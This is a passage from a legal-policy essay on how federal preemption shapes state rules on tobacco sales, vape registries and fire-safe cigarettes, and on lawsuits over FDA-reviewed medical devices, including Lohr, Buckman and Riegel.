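The First Amendment was also an obstacle to the advertising rules. The labelling act did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, but the Court struck down the rules on advertising them anyway, because those rules restricted more speech than the state could justify. That part of *Lorillard* still limits states, and it probably helps explain why few have made much use of the freedom Congress gave them in 2009.

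States had other reasons to regulate sales. Under the Synar Amendment of 1992, states could lose part of their federal money for addiction treatment if they did not enforce a ban on tobacco sales to minors. In 1998, the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to take down their billboards and stop using cartoons in advertising. The states secured by contract some limits they might not have been able to impose by law, as with Vermont's nuclear plant and California's carmakers.

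### The three layers of the Tobacco Control Act

The 2009 act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and market tobacco products. It divides power between the FDA and the states in three layers, and the FDA's *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* contains their text.

| Layer | State rules it covers |
|---|---|
| Preservation clause | Any measure stricter than the federal requirements, including one "relating to or prohibiting the sale" of tobacco, unless the preemption clause applies |
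| Preemption clause | Requirements that differ from or add to federal ones on product standards, premarket review, adulteration, misbranding, labelling, registration, good manufacturing standards and products marketed as less harmful |
| Savings clause | Requirements relating to sale, distribution, possession, reporting to the state, exposure, access, advertising, promotion or use "by individuals of any age", or to fire safety |

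In premarket review, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a new tobacco product. Two other provisions leave state taxes and product liability law alone.

A single state rule can fall under more than one of these layers. Suppose a state forbids shops to sell cigarettes with more than a certain amount of nicotine. The rule relates to sale, which the savings clause covers, but it also dictates what manufacturers must make, as a product standard does. If every sales ban escaped preemption, a state could impose any design it liked by banning the sale of all the others, as the Supreme Court observed of California's pork rule in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. But the savings clause would have little effect if all sales bans were preempted.

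The act also leaves states free to ban tobacco sales outright, though they may not set manufacturing standards. The FDA, by contrast, may set standards for cigarettes, but Congress barred it from prohibiting all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero.

### Flavour rules written as sales bans

In the 2009 act, Congress banned fruit, sweet and spice flavours in cigarettes but still allowed menthol, as well as flavours in cigars and smokeless tobacco. That October, New York City banned the sale of flavoured tobacco other than cigarettes, exempting menthol, mint and wintergreen. It let a handful of tobacco bars keep selling the banned flavours.

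A manufacturer of smokeless tobacco sued, arguing that the city had set a product standard. This was a good argument because Congress had put its own ban on cigarette flavours in the act's section on product standards. But the Second Circuit upheld the ordinance without dissent in *U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Manufacturing Co. v. City of New York* (2013). The ordinance depended only on whether the finished product had a flavour or the company marketed it as having one, and did not dictate ingredients or processes. The court warned that a sales ban would fail if it "functions as a command to tobacco manufacturers" to follow local standards. The Ninth Circuit quotes this passage in *Rocky Patel Premium Cigars, Inc. v. Bonta* (2026).

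Providence, Rhode Island, adopted a similar ban in 2012, with an exception for smoking bars. The federal appeals court for most of New England upheld it the next year. The court largely followed the New York reasoning and noted that the city had not banned flavoured products everywhere. Providence also barred shops from accepting coupons or giving multi-pack discounts on tobacco. The industry challenged that rule under the labelling act, since a discount is a form of promotion. The court held that the rule regulated the manner of promotion, not its content, so the 2009 exception protected it. Providence is one of the clearer cases of a city using the power that Massachusetts had lacked in *Lorillard*.

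Los Angeles County's 2019 ban on flavoured tobacco sales covered menthol cigarettes and did not exempt bars, so the companies could argue that it went beyond anything the earlier courts had approved. They also argued that a county could regulate how shops sold flavoured tobacco but could not prohibit its sale, because the preservation clause refers to measures "relating to or prohibiting" sales, while the savings clause refers only to requirements "relating to" sales.

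A divided Ninth Circuit upheld the county's ban on selling flavoured tobacco products in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. County of Los Angeles* (2022). The majority held that the federal government sets "the standards for tobacco products", while states and localities keep their traditional control over sales. It reasoned that a ban on selling a product relates to sales as plainly as a rule on shops' opening hours would. States and localities could "opt out of the market", but they could not set the terms on which manufacturers made products for it. Judge Ryan Nelson dissented, arguing that the ban was a product standard and that the county could not escape that by enforcing it against shops. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

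Nelson had a point about the effect on manufacturers. To keep selling in Los Angeles County, a company has to offer an unflavoured product, much as a slaughterhouse had to change its practices to sell pork in California. But the tobacco act, unlike the meat act, has a clause exempting state sales rules from preemption, and elsewhere it names sales prohibitions among the measures it preserves. The majority's reading fits that wording better, though its distinction between banning a flavoured product and setting a standard for an unflavoured one is thin.

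Edina, a suburb of Minneapolis, banned flavoured tobacco in 2020. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, Iowa and five other states, upheld the ban in *Edina* (2023). In *Iowans for Alternatives to Smoking & Tobacco, Inc. v. Mosiman* (2026), the court summarised that ruling as placing a state rule "framed as a 'sales ban'" under the savings clause. This wording comes close to treating the label as decisive, which the Second Circuit had refused to do. The court in *Edina* also found too little in the record to conclude that the ban obstructed Congress's purposes.

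These cases explain how flavour bans survived, but they don't show that preemption made governments write them as sales bans. Maine and New Jersey restricted the sale of flavoured cigarettes in 2007 and 2008, before the federal act existed. Canada's national government banned flavouring additives in the manufacture of cigarettes, but Nova Scotia still banned menthol sales in 2015. A state or province usually has more shops than cigarette factories, so it naturally regulates sales. Preemption probably had more influence on how these laws define a flavour. Drafters describe the taste or smell of the finished product because a list of forbidden ingredients would look much more like a manufacturing standard.

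That choice has a drawback. After California's flavour ban took effect in December 2022, companies sold cigarettes that contained synthetic coolants instead of menthol and marketed the cigarettes as non-menthol. A rule on ingredients could have named the coolants. California instead amended its definition of a flavour in 2024 to include a cooling sensation.

### New York's warning signs

In 2009 New York City's Board of Health also required a health warning, ordering every tobacco retailer to post a sign near the till or tobacco display with a graphic image of the harm smoking can cause, such as a diseased lung. Shops and cigarette companies sued under the labelling act, and both the trial court and the appeals court ruled against the city, according to Justia's summary of the Second Circuit's *23-34 94th St. Grocery Corp. v. NY City Bd. of Health* (2012).

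The Second Circuit treated a shop's display of cigarettes as promotion. Requiring a warning beside the display therefore changed the content of the promotion, and the 2009 exception covers only its time, place and manner. The city could still run anti-smoking campaigns on its own posters.

Seven months later the same court upheld the city's flavour ban. New York could therefore stop shops from selling cherry-flavoured snuff but could not make them hang a picture of a lung beside the cigarettes. The ban interferes more with a shop's business, but it survived because Congress had exempted sales rules from preemption and had kept control of health messages about cigarettes largely for itself.

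The two tobacco statutes also give officials different incentives when they explain their rules. Massachusetts had to deny that its advertising rules were about health. A state defending a sales ban can say that it is protecting health, because the savings clause covers rules on sales whatever their purpose. When an appeals court ruled for Iowa in a dispute over vaping, the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, spoke openly of carcinogens and of protecting children. Vermont's legislators lacked that freedom and had looked for another word for safety.

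### State registries of vaping products

The federal act did not originally cover e-cigarettes. The FDA extended its authority to them in 2016, when thousands were already on sale, and it has been slow to review applications and to remove unauthorised products. According to Law360's *Appellate Vape Rulings May Expand State Regulation Powers* (2026), some reviews have taken five years or more, although the statutory deadline is 180 days. The agency has authorised only 45 vaping products, from five companies. Most of the others on sale are illegal under federal law, but only the federal government may bring proceedings to enforce it.

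States have responded with registries, also called directories. Iowa's 2024 law is typical. Shops may sell only listed products. To list its products, a manufacturer must pay $100 for each and certify, under penalty of perjury, that each either has FDA authorisation or meets three conditions: it was on the American market by August 8, 2016, the company applied to the FDA by September 9, 2020, and no final decision has taken effect. North Carolina's version costs a manufacturer $2,000 at first and $500 for each annual renewal, and lets a shop's competitors sue it for selling unlisted vapes.

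A registry seems to intrude directly on premarket review, which the preemption clause covers. An Iowa trial judge blocked the state's law in May 2025, calling it "parasitic" on the federal statute because it transferred the FDA's discretion over enforcement to the state. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in *Court Upholds California Ban on Flavored Tobacco* that Iowa would have had a better chance with "a flat-out ban". On that view, a state could ban all vapes but could not limit the ban to those already illegal under federal law.

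Two appeals courts rejected this view on July 30, 2026. In the Iowa case, Judge Steven Grasz accepted that the registry involved premarket review but held that the savings clause covered it because it regulated sale, distribution and reporting to the state. He also rejected implied preemption, reasoning that a state does not obstruct federal law by demanding compliance with it. He relied on a 1949 decision that let California punish people for arranging transport by carriers that lacked a federal permit. The vaping companies argued that the FDA had deliberately tolerated some unauthorised products as safer substitutes for cigarettes. Grasz answered that an agency's enforcement priorities are not federal law and so cannot preempt state law.

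Judge Stephanie Thacker reached the same result for North Carolina in *Vapor Technology Association v. Wooten* (2026), on narrower grounds. The challengers relied on *Buckman*, a 2001 medical device case about who may police fraud on the FDA. Thacker read it to mean that a state enforces the federal statute only if it must prove a violation of that statute. North Carolina officials need to prove only that a shop sold a product missing from the state's list. A company with full FDA authorisation would still break state law if it did not pay its annual fee.

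Thacker's distinction is rather formal. A new vape usually stays off the list because it lacks federal authorisation, so the state has only added a step between the federal violation and the state penalty. Grasz described the Iowa law more candidly, as a copy of the federal rule, and defended it on that basis. But neither judge fully answers the objection raised in Law360 that Congress also chose who would enforce the act. Judge James Loken, who had a similar concern, agreed that the Iowa injunction should be lifted but called the case difficult. He thought that without evidence of how Iowa would use the registry, nobody could say whether it obstructed federal enforcement.

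The rulings came early in each case, so the challengers could still win on a fuller record. So far, though, the states have mostly won. Another appeals court had ruled for Wisconsin in April. A trial judge blocked Virginia's directory in December 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Court Bars Enforcement of Virginia Vapor Directory Pending Fourth Circuit Ruling* (2025). The appeals court suspended that order and refused in March to reconsider, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Won't Rehear Order Staying Virginia Vape Registry Injunction* (2026). Challenges were pending in three other federal circuits in August.

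The savings clause gave states a lawful way to create registries, but preemption does not explain why so many states wanted them. A powerful industry and many public health officials already supported the idea. Lobbyists for R.J. Reynolds and Altria, two of the largest tobacco companies, declared their support as soon as the Iowa bill appeared, according to the trial court's order on FindLaw. R.J. Reynolds had earlier asked the U.S. International Trade Commission to act against unauthorised vapes, but the commission refused because doing so would usurp the FDA's role. Both companies' corporate groups sell vapes that the FDA has authorised, so a registry removes competitors from the shelves.

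Iowa planned to publish its first list on November 16 and will begin imposing penalties on December 17, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue's *Vapor Products Directory*. Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa vape retailers brace for steep losses as the state limits sales* (2026) reports that one chain of shops expects to lose more than $300,000.

### California's list of unflavoured products

California uses a list to enforce its own flavour rule rather than a federal rule. Under a 2024 law, a manufacturer must apply to the state's attorney general and certify that each product lacks a characterising flavour, and shops may sell only the products the attorney general has listed. If a company has described a product to the public as flavoured, the attorney general must presume that it is, though the company can rebut the presumption.

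The makers of premium cigars objected that California was making them prove something true by definition, since the FDA defines a premium cigar as one with no flavour other than tobacco. They also change their blends often, and each variant needs its own application. Rocky Patel, one of the companies, estimated that it had paid nearly $50,000 in initial fees and would owe about $35,000 a year, and it expected to stop selling half of its products in the state. On December 23, 2025, a federal trial judge refused to block the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Cigar Makers Lose Bid to Block Tobacco Product List* (2025). A state judge also refused in a parallel case three weeks later.

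The Ninth Circuit affirmed the federal ruling in August 2026. Judge Patrick Bumatay assumed, without deciding, that the list was a requirement relating to premarket review. He held that the savings clause protected the list because shops can sell only the products on it. The cigar makers argued that the clause covers only rules on retailers. Bumatay replied that the clause doesn't specify whom a state may regulate, and that distribution and reporting to the state often happen outside shops. The cigar makers also argued that the list was an innovation with no place in the states' traditional regulation of tobacco. California's attorney general compared it with state laws that require cigarette makers to certify that their products meet a fire safety standard. Bumatay wrote that even a new method would be an exercise of the state's historic authority over tobacco.

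The decision makes the savings clause considerably more useful to states because they can require manufacturers, as well as shops, to file applications, submit samples and pay fees. But Bumatay wrote that the savings clause "must give way" if a sales ban would force companies to make their products to a particular standard. Rocky Patel had not claimed it would have to change its cigars, and a company that did have to change its product might have a better case.

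### What the sales rules achieved

Sales of the flavoured tobacco products covered by New York City's ban fell by 87 per cent after enforcement began, according to retail data in *New York City flavoured tobacco product sales ban evaluation* (Farley and Johns, 2017). In the paper's survey data, the city's teenagers had 37 per cent lower odds of ever having tried flavoured tobacco in 2013 than in 2010, and 28 per cent lower odds of using any tobacco product. The survey compared teenagers in one city before and after the ban, so other causes may account for some of the decline in teenage use.

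Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes along with other flavoured tobacco in June 2020. *Association of Cigarette Sales With Comprehensive Menthol Flavor Ban in Massachusetts* (Asare et al., 2022) compared cigarette sales there with sales in states without a ban. In each four-week period, menthol sales fell by about 372 packs per 1,000 people relative to the other states, while sales of unflavoured cigarettes rose by about 120, offsetting roughly a third of the fall. The figures come from shops in Massachusetts, so the remaining fall overstates the drop in smoking if people bought menthols in New Hampshire.

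Bans on flavoured vapes may have a worse side effect, which is an increase in smoking. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) compared survey responses from adults aged 18 to 29 in states with and without restrictions. Daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points in states with restrictions, but daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. Cigarettes are much more dangerous than vapes, so that much extra smoking could cancel or reverse the health benefit of less vaping. An earlier study by Friedman found that smoking among San Francisco's high school students rose relative to other school districts after the city banned flavours. That finding is weaker because, as Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out, the city's students had answered the survey before enforcement began.

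Registries have done little so far. *New Study Finds E-Cigarette Directory Laws Did Not Lead to Sustained Reductions* (2026), from the CDC Foundation, a public health charity, compares the first three states to adopt them with similar states that had none, using shop scanner data from January 2021 to April 2025. It reports no significant effect on nicotine sales in Alabama or Oklahoma. In Louisiana, sales fell, recovered within eight months and then passed their earlier level. By the end of the study period, more than half of the nicotine sold in vapes in all three states came from unlisted products. The laws had survived or avoided preemption, but shops were not obeying them. The study covers three of the 17 states with such laws, and stricter enforcement elsewhere might produce better results.

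### Fire-safe cigarettes

The savings clause lets states decide how companies make cigarettes only for fire safety. A cigarette left on a sofa can smoulder long enough to set it alight. In June 2004 New York became the first state to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is smoking them. In the standard test, a laboratory lays 40 lit cigarettes on layers of filter paper, and no more than a quarter may burn to the end. Manufacturers usually comply by adding thin bands of denser paper, which slow the burning by letting in less air.

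Other states copied the standard, and by 2012 all fifty had it. Most had acted before the 2009 act passed, so the carve-out preserved what states were already doing rather than prompting it. The laws also affected cigarettes sold in other states, because manufacturers found it easier to change all their American production than to make separate cigarettes for different states.

In *Effectiveness of the Cigarette Ignition Propensity Standard in Preventing Unintentional Residential Fires in Massachusetts*, Alpert and colleagues (2014) evaluated the Massachusetts law, which took effect in 2008. They compared the 1,629 accidental home fires caused by cigarettes from 2004 to 2010 with accidental home fires that had other causes. The law was associated with a 28 per cent reduction in the odds that a fire had started with a cigarette. The reduction was largest for fires that began in furniture and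 bedding, as one would expect if the paper bands were working. They found no clear reduction among fires that injured or killed someone, but they had far fewer of those to analyse.

In *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths in the United States*, Yau and Marshall (2014) found that the laws were associated with a 19 per cent reduction in the national rate of deaths from home fires. That seems high for a measure that affects only fires started by cigarettes. Smoking was declining over the same years, and states adopted the standard so close together that few were left for comparison. The Massachusetts result is more convincing because it compares cigarette fires with other fires in the same homes and years.

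Because these fire-safety laws regulated the cigarette itself, every smoker got a slightly safer one, including those who never read a warning or would have driven to another state for their usual brand. The 2009 act lets states require cigarettes that are less likely to start a fire, but not ones that are less likely to cause cancer or addiction.

### Nicotine levels and birth-year bans

The clearest loss for states is the power to limit nicotine, the drug that keeps people smoking. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a cap of 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a cut of well over 90 per cent for an ordinary cigarette. The agency estimated that by 2100 the cap would stop about 48 million young people from taking up smoking. A state could not adopt such a cap as a manufacturing standard. If it instead banned the sale of cigarettes above the cap, it would probably lose in the Second and Ninth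 Circuits, because the ban would dictate exactly what manufacturers make. The Eighth Circuit's description of *Edina* could be read to allow such a ban, but no court would have to read it that way.

But states had not capped nicotine in cigarettes when they were free to, so this was not a retreat. Some have since found partial substitutes for a cap. A 2019 Massachusetts law lets only adult-only tobacco shops and smoking bars sell vapes with more than 35 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. The law limits where people can buy the stronger product instead of capping its strength.

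Birth-year bans are a more ambitious substitute. Since 2021 Brookline, a town next to Boston, has barred shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2000, so the minimum age in effect rises by a year every year. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the by-law in 2024 against a challenge under state law, and more than a dozen other towns in the state have adopted similar rules. The federal savings clause seems to protect these bans, since it covers sales to "individuals of any age".

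A birth-year ban could eventually achieve more than a nicotine cap, since in principle it ends legal sales altogether. But it does nothing for smokers old enough to keep buying, who face most of the illness and death that tobacco will cause in the next few decades. People can also easily avoid a town's ban by shopping in the next town. The bans are too new, and the towns too small, to provide good evidence on whether fewer people take up smoking.

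New Zealand is a useful comparison because its parliament could both ban sales by birth year and limit nicotine. In December 2022 it passed a birth-year ban, a very low nicotine limit and a steep cut in the number of shops selling tobacco. A new government repealed the package in early 2024, before the main parts took effect, so the only evidence of its effects comes from modelling. *Tobacco endgame intervention impacts on health gains and Māori:non-Māori health inequity* (Ait Ouakrim et al., 2023) simulated each part and attributed most of the health gain to the nicotine limit. That result depends heavily on how smokers would respond to cigarettes with almost no nicotine, which nobody has observed across a whole country. If the model is roughly right, an American state that adopts a birth-year ban is using a slower and less effective measure than the nicotine limit, which would help current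 smokers most but which federal law bars states from imposing.

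## Why did medical device preemption change lawsuits more than statutes?

State legislatures adapted to tobacco preemption by regulating sales instead of advertising. They have done much less with medical devices. After Congress preempted state device rules in 1976, the only exemptions states won concerned the sale of hearing aids. But every state already had tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, and it covered devices without any new statute. The main disputes over device preemption have therefore been about lawsuits, and patients' lawyers have done more than legislators to fit their demands to what Congress left to the states.

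### The 1976 bar

Until 1976 the federal government did not review new medical devices before they went on sale. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, helped change that. About 2.2 million American women used it, and a congressional report linked it to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Some states were already regulating devices. California began requiring approval of new ones in 1970, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) cites a count of 13 state device statutes by 1976.

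Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the FDA the job of reviewing devices. Section 360k, in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices* (1976), preempts a state requirement "with respect to a device" if it is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for the device and if it relates to safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal requirement covers.

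The FDA may exempt a state rule that is stricter than the federal one. It may also exempt a rule that "compelling local conditions" require, provided that a company can follow it without breaking federal law. States are in a weaker position here than California is under the Clean Air Act, where the EPA must grant a waiver unless it finds a specified defect. The FDA can refuse an exemption even when the state's rule is plainly stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements* (1978), it must refuse if it decides that the exemption would do public health more harm than good, and it also weighs the possible burden on interstate trade. A state must also enact its rule before it can apply for an exemption.

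The same regulations list state laws that need no exemption because the FDA does not consider them preempted. These include requirements "of general applicability" whose purpose relates to other products as well as devices, such as electrical codes. States may also license the professionals who sell devices, write specifications into their own purchasing contracts and set criteria for what Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, will pay for. A state hospital could therefore insist on a safer infusion pump than the FDA requires, but the state's purchasing contracts would not protect patients in private hospitals.

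### What states asked for on hearing aids

In 1977 the FDA required people to have a medical evaluation before buying a hearing aid, mainly because it worried that someone with a treatable ear disease would buy one instead of seeing a doctor. Adults could waive the evaluation, but Massachusetts thought dealers were abusing the waiver. In January 1978 the state passed a law that let only religious objectors skip the evaluation and required every buyer to have a hearing test from a physician or an audiologist.

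Massachusetts applied for an exemption that June. The FDA took until October 1980 to decide, and it let the state require the hearing test only for children under 18. It reasoned that a compulsory test for adults might raise the price without ensuring that a hearing aid would help. It also found no convincing evidence that dealers were abusing the waiver. Of the 39 states that answered an FDA survey, only Massachusetts reported major problems, and it had not documented them.

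In *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes*, Chief Judge Frank Coffin (1982), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, upheld the FDA's refusal. He agreed with the agency that the state had to show its rule would benefit public health. Massachusetts complained, fairly, that under this standard the FDA would approve only what it had already decided to require nationally. Coffin allowed the agency to rely on its original reasons for rejecting a requirement unless a state brought new evidence. He upheld the decision even though the FDA had counted on strong dealer licensing to protect buyers, and Massachusetts did not license dealers.

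Other states had mixed results. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing of Specific State and Local Exemptions*, which predates the FDA's 2022 changes, has entries for 21 states and the District of Columbia. Sixteen of the 22 entries record at least one exemption, and six record only refusals. For example, the FDA let Ohio keep rules on what sellers had to disclose but refused to let New Jersey set a technical standard for testing sites.

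States had also sought broader powers. A House committee had cited California's device law as an example of what the FDA should exempt from preemption. But in 1980 the FDA refused exemptions for eight sections of that law as they applied to devices, though the eight did not include the sections on premarket approval. It also refused to let California adopt certain quality standards for eyewear.

Preemption only partly explains why states wrote few device statutes after 1976. They had started regulating devices because the federal government did not, and once the FDA took over, they had less reason to pay for their own reviewers. Legislatures might have left the subject to the FDA even if Congress had let them continue.

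### Over-the-counter hearing aids

In 2017 Congress told the FDA to let adults with mild to moderate hearing loss buy hearing aids without seeing a professional. The law preempts state requirements that differ from the federal rules, are "specifically related to hearing products" and would "restrict or interfere with" the sale or use of these devices. It provides for no exemptions, but it preserves people's right to sue under state laws on product liability, warranties and consumer protection.

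The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022), the rule that put this into effect, explains which state laws survive. A warranty law for assistive devices generally would, because it also covers products such as wheelchairs. A reasonable return period for hearing aids alone, such as 60 days, probably would too, because it makes buying one less risky and so promotes sales. But the FDA would consider a law preempted if it looked general but in practice applied specifically to hearing products and restricted their sale. The manufacturers' trade association reviewed every state's laws and asked the FDA about licensing, receipts, returns, advertising and warranties, according to Hearing Review's *Consumer Protections for All Hearing Aids*.

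The 2022 rule also repealed the federal conditions for selling hearing aids, so the FDA removed the old exemption decisions that depended on them. One was its 1980 refusal to exempt Rhode Island's requirement that buyers have a physician's certificate. With the federal conditions gone, federal law no longer preempted that requirement for prescription hearing aids, although the 2017 law still barred it for over-the-counter ones. Rhode Island's own health department had asked the FDA to keep the refusal in place because the certificate added cost and delay. By June 2026, the federal list of exemptions contained only the refusals to California.

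### Twenty hours or 1,200

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and Class III includes the most dangerous, such as replacement heart valves. A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and labelling. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

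Congress let devices already on the market in 1976 stay there until the FDA required them to get approval. To avoid giving their makers a monopoly, it also let other companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. The FDA decides whether a device is equivalent through a shorter review called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the original act.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
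|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | Whether the device is equivalent to an existing one | Whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Average review time, 1987 figures | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Devices authorised in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |
| State claims that the device's design was unsafe | Largely available | Largely preempted |

Congress expected clearance, the lighter route, to be a temporary exception, but the FDA could not keep up with full reviews. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1996) cited a 1990 congressional finding that 80 per cent of new Class III devices were still reaching the market through clearance. The last row of the table comes from the Supreme Court's decisions in that case and in *Riegel*.

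### Lora Lohr's pacemaker

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker made by Medtronic. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defective lead, the part that carries electrical signals to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as equivalent to older ones. Lohr sued in Florida for negligence and under strict liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for an unreasonably dangerous product without proof that it was careless. Medtronic argued that section 360k preempted the whole suit.

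The Supreme Court let all of Lohr's claims proceed. Stevens wrote that clearance was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. The agency had warned Medtronic that the clearance letter did not "in any way denote official FDA approval". The federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to the lead, but they covered almost every device and were too general to displace Florida's duties. Those duties were also general, requiring every manufacturer to take reasonable care and warn of dangers.

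Stevens added that a state may award damages when the duties it imposes on companies "parallel" federal requirements. If Florida and federal law require a company to do the same thing, a lawsuit only gives the company another reason to do it. Patients injured by fully reviewed devices later depended on this argument.

Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote for some of these conclusions, but he thought federal law could preempt some tort suits. He gave the example of a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. If that rule barred a state agency from requiring a one-inch wire instead, he reasoned, it should also bar a jury from holding the manufacturer liable for failing to use one. Four other justices agreed that a tort duty could count as a state "requirement".

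### Bone screws and fraud on the FDA

The manufacturer AcroMed wanted to sell a bone screw device for spinal surgery. The FDA refused to clear it in 1984 and again in 1985, when AcroMed had help from a consulting firm, Buckman. The companies then split the device into its parts, called them "nested bone plates" and "cancellous bone screws", and applied to sell them for use in arms and legs. The FDA cleared them for that purpose in February 1986. Surgeons could still put them in spines, because doctors may use a device for purposes the FDA has not approved.

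Injured patients filed some 2,300 lawsuits. Many alleged that the companies had deceived the FDA about how surgeons would use the screws, and that the screws would never have reached the market otherwise. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that these claims could not proceed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven of them, relied on implied preemption instead of section 360k. He wrote that the FDA can investigate fraud itself and choose among penalties, and that lawsuits in fifty states would interfere with those choices. He also reasoned that companies might protect themselves by sending the agency documents it didn't need, or avoid seeking clearance for a device that doctors could put to other good uses.

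The Product Liability Advisory Council (PLAC, 2023) told defence lawyers that courts generally accept that *Buckman* bars private parties from enforcing the federal device law and from asking a jury to decide whether a company told the FDA the truth. *Buckman* therefore limits suits over cleared devices too, although patients can still argue that such a device was badly designed.

### Charles Riegel's catheter

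In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as his or inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it ruptured. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery and sued Medtronic under New York law.

The catheter had gone through premarket approval, and this time the manufacturer won by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company must make an approved device almost exactly as its application specifies, so approval, unlike clearance, imposes federal requirements specific to that device. He also held that New York's tort duties were state requirements. A jury that found the approved design unsafe would be demanding something "different from, or in addition to" what the FDA had approved.

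Riegel's widow, who had taken over the case, replied that New York's duties applied to every product and so were not requirements "with respect to" devices. She cited the FDA regulation on laws of general applicability. The federal government, supporting Medtronic, said that the regulation protected laws that affected devices only incidentally, while tort duties "directly regulate" a device's design. Scalia found this "less than compelling", since the electrical codes that the regulation expressly protects could also be said to regulate design directly. But he concluded that the regulation added only confusion and that nothing in the statute limited preemption to laws about devices alone. The regulation's exception for laws of "general applicability" therefore did not protect tort duties, even though tort law is among the most general bodies of state law. Proposals to preempt state AI law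 contain versions of the same phrase.

Stevens agreed that the wording of section 360k covered Riegel's claims, but he saw no sign that Congress had meant to stop injured patients from suing. Congress had been worried about state approval systems such as California's. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented for that reason. She also noted that the decision left open whether section 360k preempts a claim about a defect discovered only after approval.

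### Rewriting the catheter claim

The Riegels' 1999 complaint challenged the catheter's design, testing, labelling, manufacture and sale. The jury would have considered whether a careful company would have made a stronger balloon, for the design claim, and whether the warnings were clear enough, for the labelling claim. Medtronic could have lost on either claim even if it had followed the FDA's specifications exactly, so *Riegel* bars both.

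A parallel claim has to allege that the company broke a federal requirement. Suppose the approved specifications set a minimum thickness for the balloon, and factory records showed that Riegel's catheter came from a batch that was too thin. His lawyers could then plead four things:

- The FDA's approval required the thicker balloon.
- Riegel's catheter did not meet that specification.
- New York law separately requires manufacturers to take care in making their products.
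- The thin balloon caused the rupture.

The patient still sues the same company over the same injury, but now alleges a manufacturing error instead of a bad design. But if every catheter matched the specifications and the approved balloon was simply too weak, the patient has no parallel claim.

The Riegels had a claim of this kind. The trial court let them argue that Medtronic broke federal manufacturing standards, and also that it broke an express promise about the catheter. Medtronic later won on both claims without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether the other claims could also count as parallel, because the Riegels had not raised that argument in time.

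### Where courts disagree about parallel claims

A patient's claim is preempted under *Riegel* if it would require more of the company than federal law does, and under *Buckman* if it exists only because the company broke federal law. The patient's lawyers have to bring a claim that fits between these two rules, a space the Eighth Circuit called a "narrow gap" in 2010.

Courts disagree about how much a patient must know before suing. The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of patients' claims over the Sprint Fidelis, a Medtronic lead for implanted defibrillators, partly because they had not identified a specific federal requirement that Medtronic broke in making the leads. In the same year the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, let a woman with a failed hip implant rely on the FDA's general rules for manufacturing quality. It reasoned that the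 detailed specifications were confidential, so she could not be expected to quote them before the company had handed over its records. The Seventh Circuit's approach is more sensible, because otherwise a company could defeat a good claim by withholding the evidence.

Courts also disagree about whether patients can sue a company for failing to send the FDA the injury reports that federal law requires. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit allowed an Arizona patient to argue that this failure also broke a state duty to warn, because the FDA could have passed the warning on to doctors. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected a similar claim in 2017 as too close to the fraud claims in *Buckman*. A year later Arizona's highest court held that Arizona law contained no duty to report to the FDA, which removed the basis for the Ninth Circuit's ruling in that state. A parallel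 claim needs a state duty as well as a federal one, so the same conduct can lead to liability in one state and not in another.

### Does federal review make up for the lost claims?

*Riegel* has left patients with the weakest state-law protection against the highest-risk devices. Scalia defended this result by arguing that the FDA has already weighed those devices' risks against their benefits. A jury sees the patient a device injured, he wrote, but "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". He cited a heart pump for children that the FDA allowed even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A jury might blame the pump for a child's death, but without it more children might die. After approval, manufacturers must still report serious injuries, and the FDA can withdraw a device.

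Ginsburg answered that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet patients had been suing drug companies for decades. The Supreme Court allowed one such suit a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Ginsburg also quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough regulation may miss a problem. When that happens, the device law gives an injured patient no federal claim for compensation. *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a law review note, likewise objects that patients bear the consequences of the FDA's mistakes.

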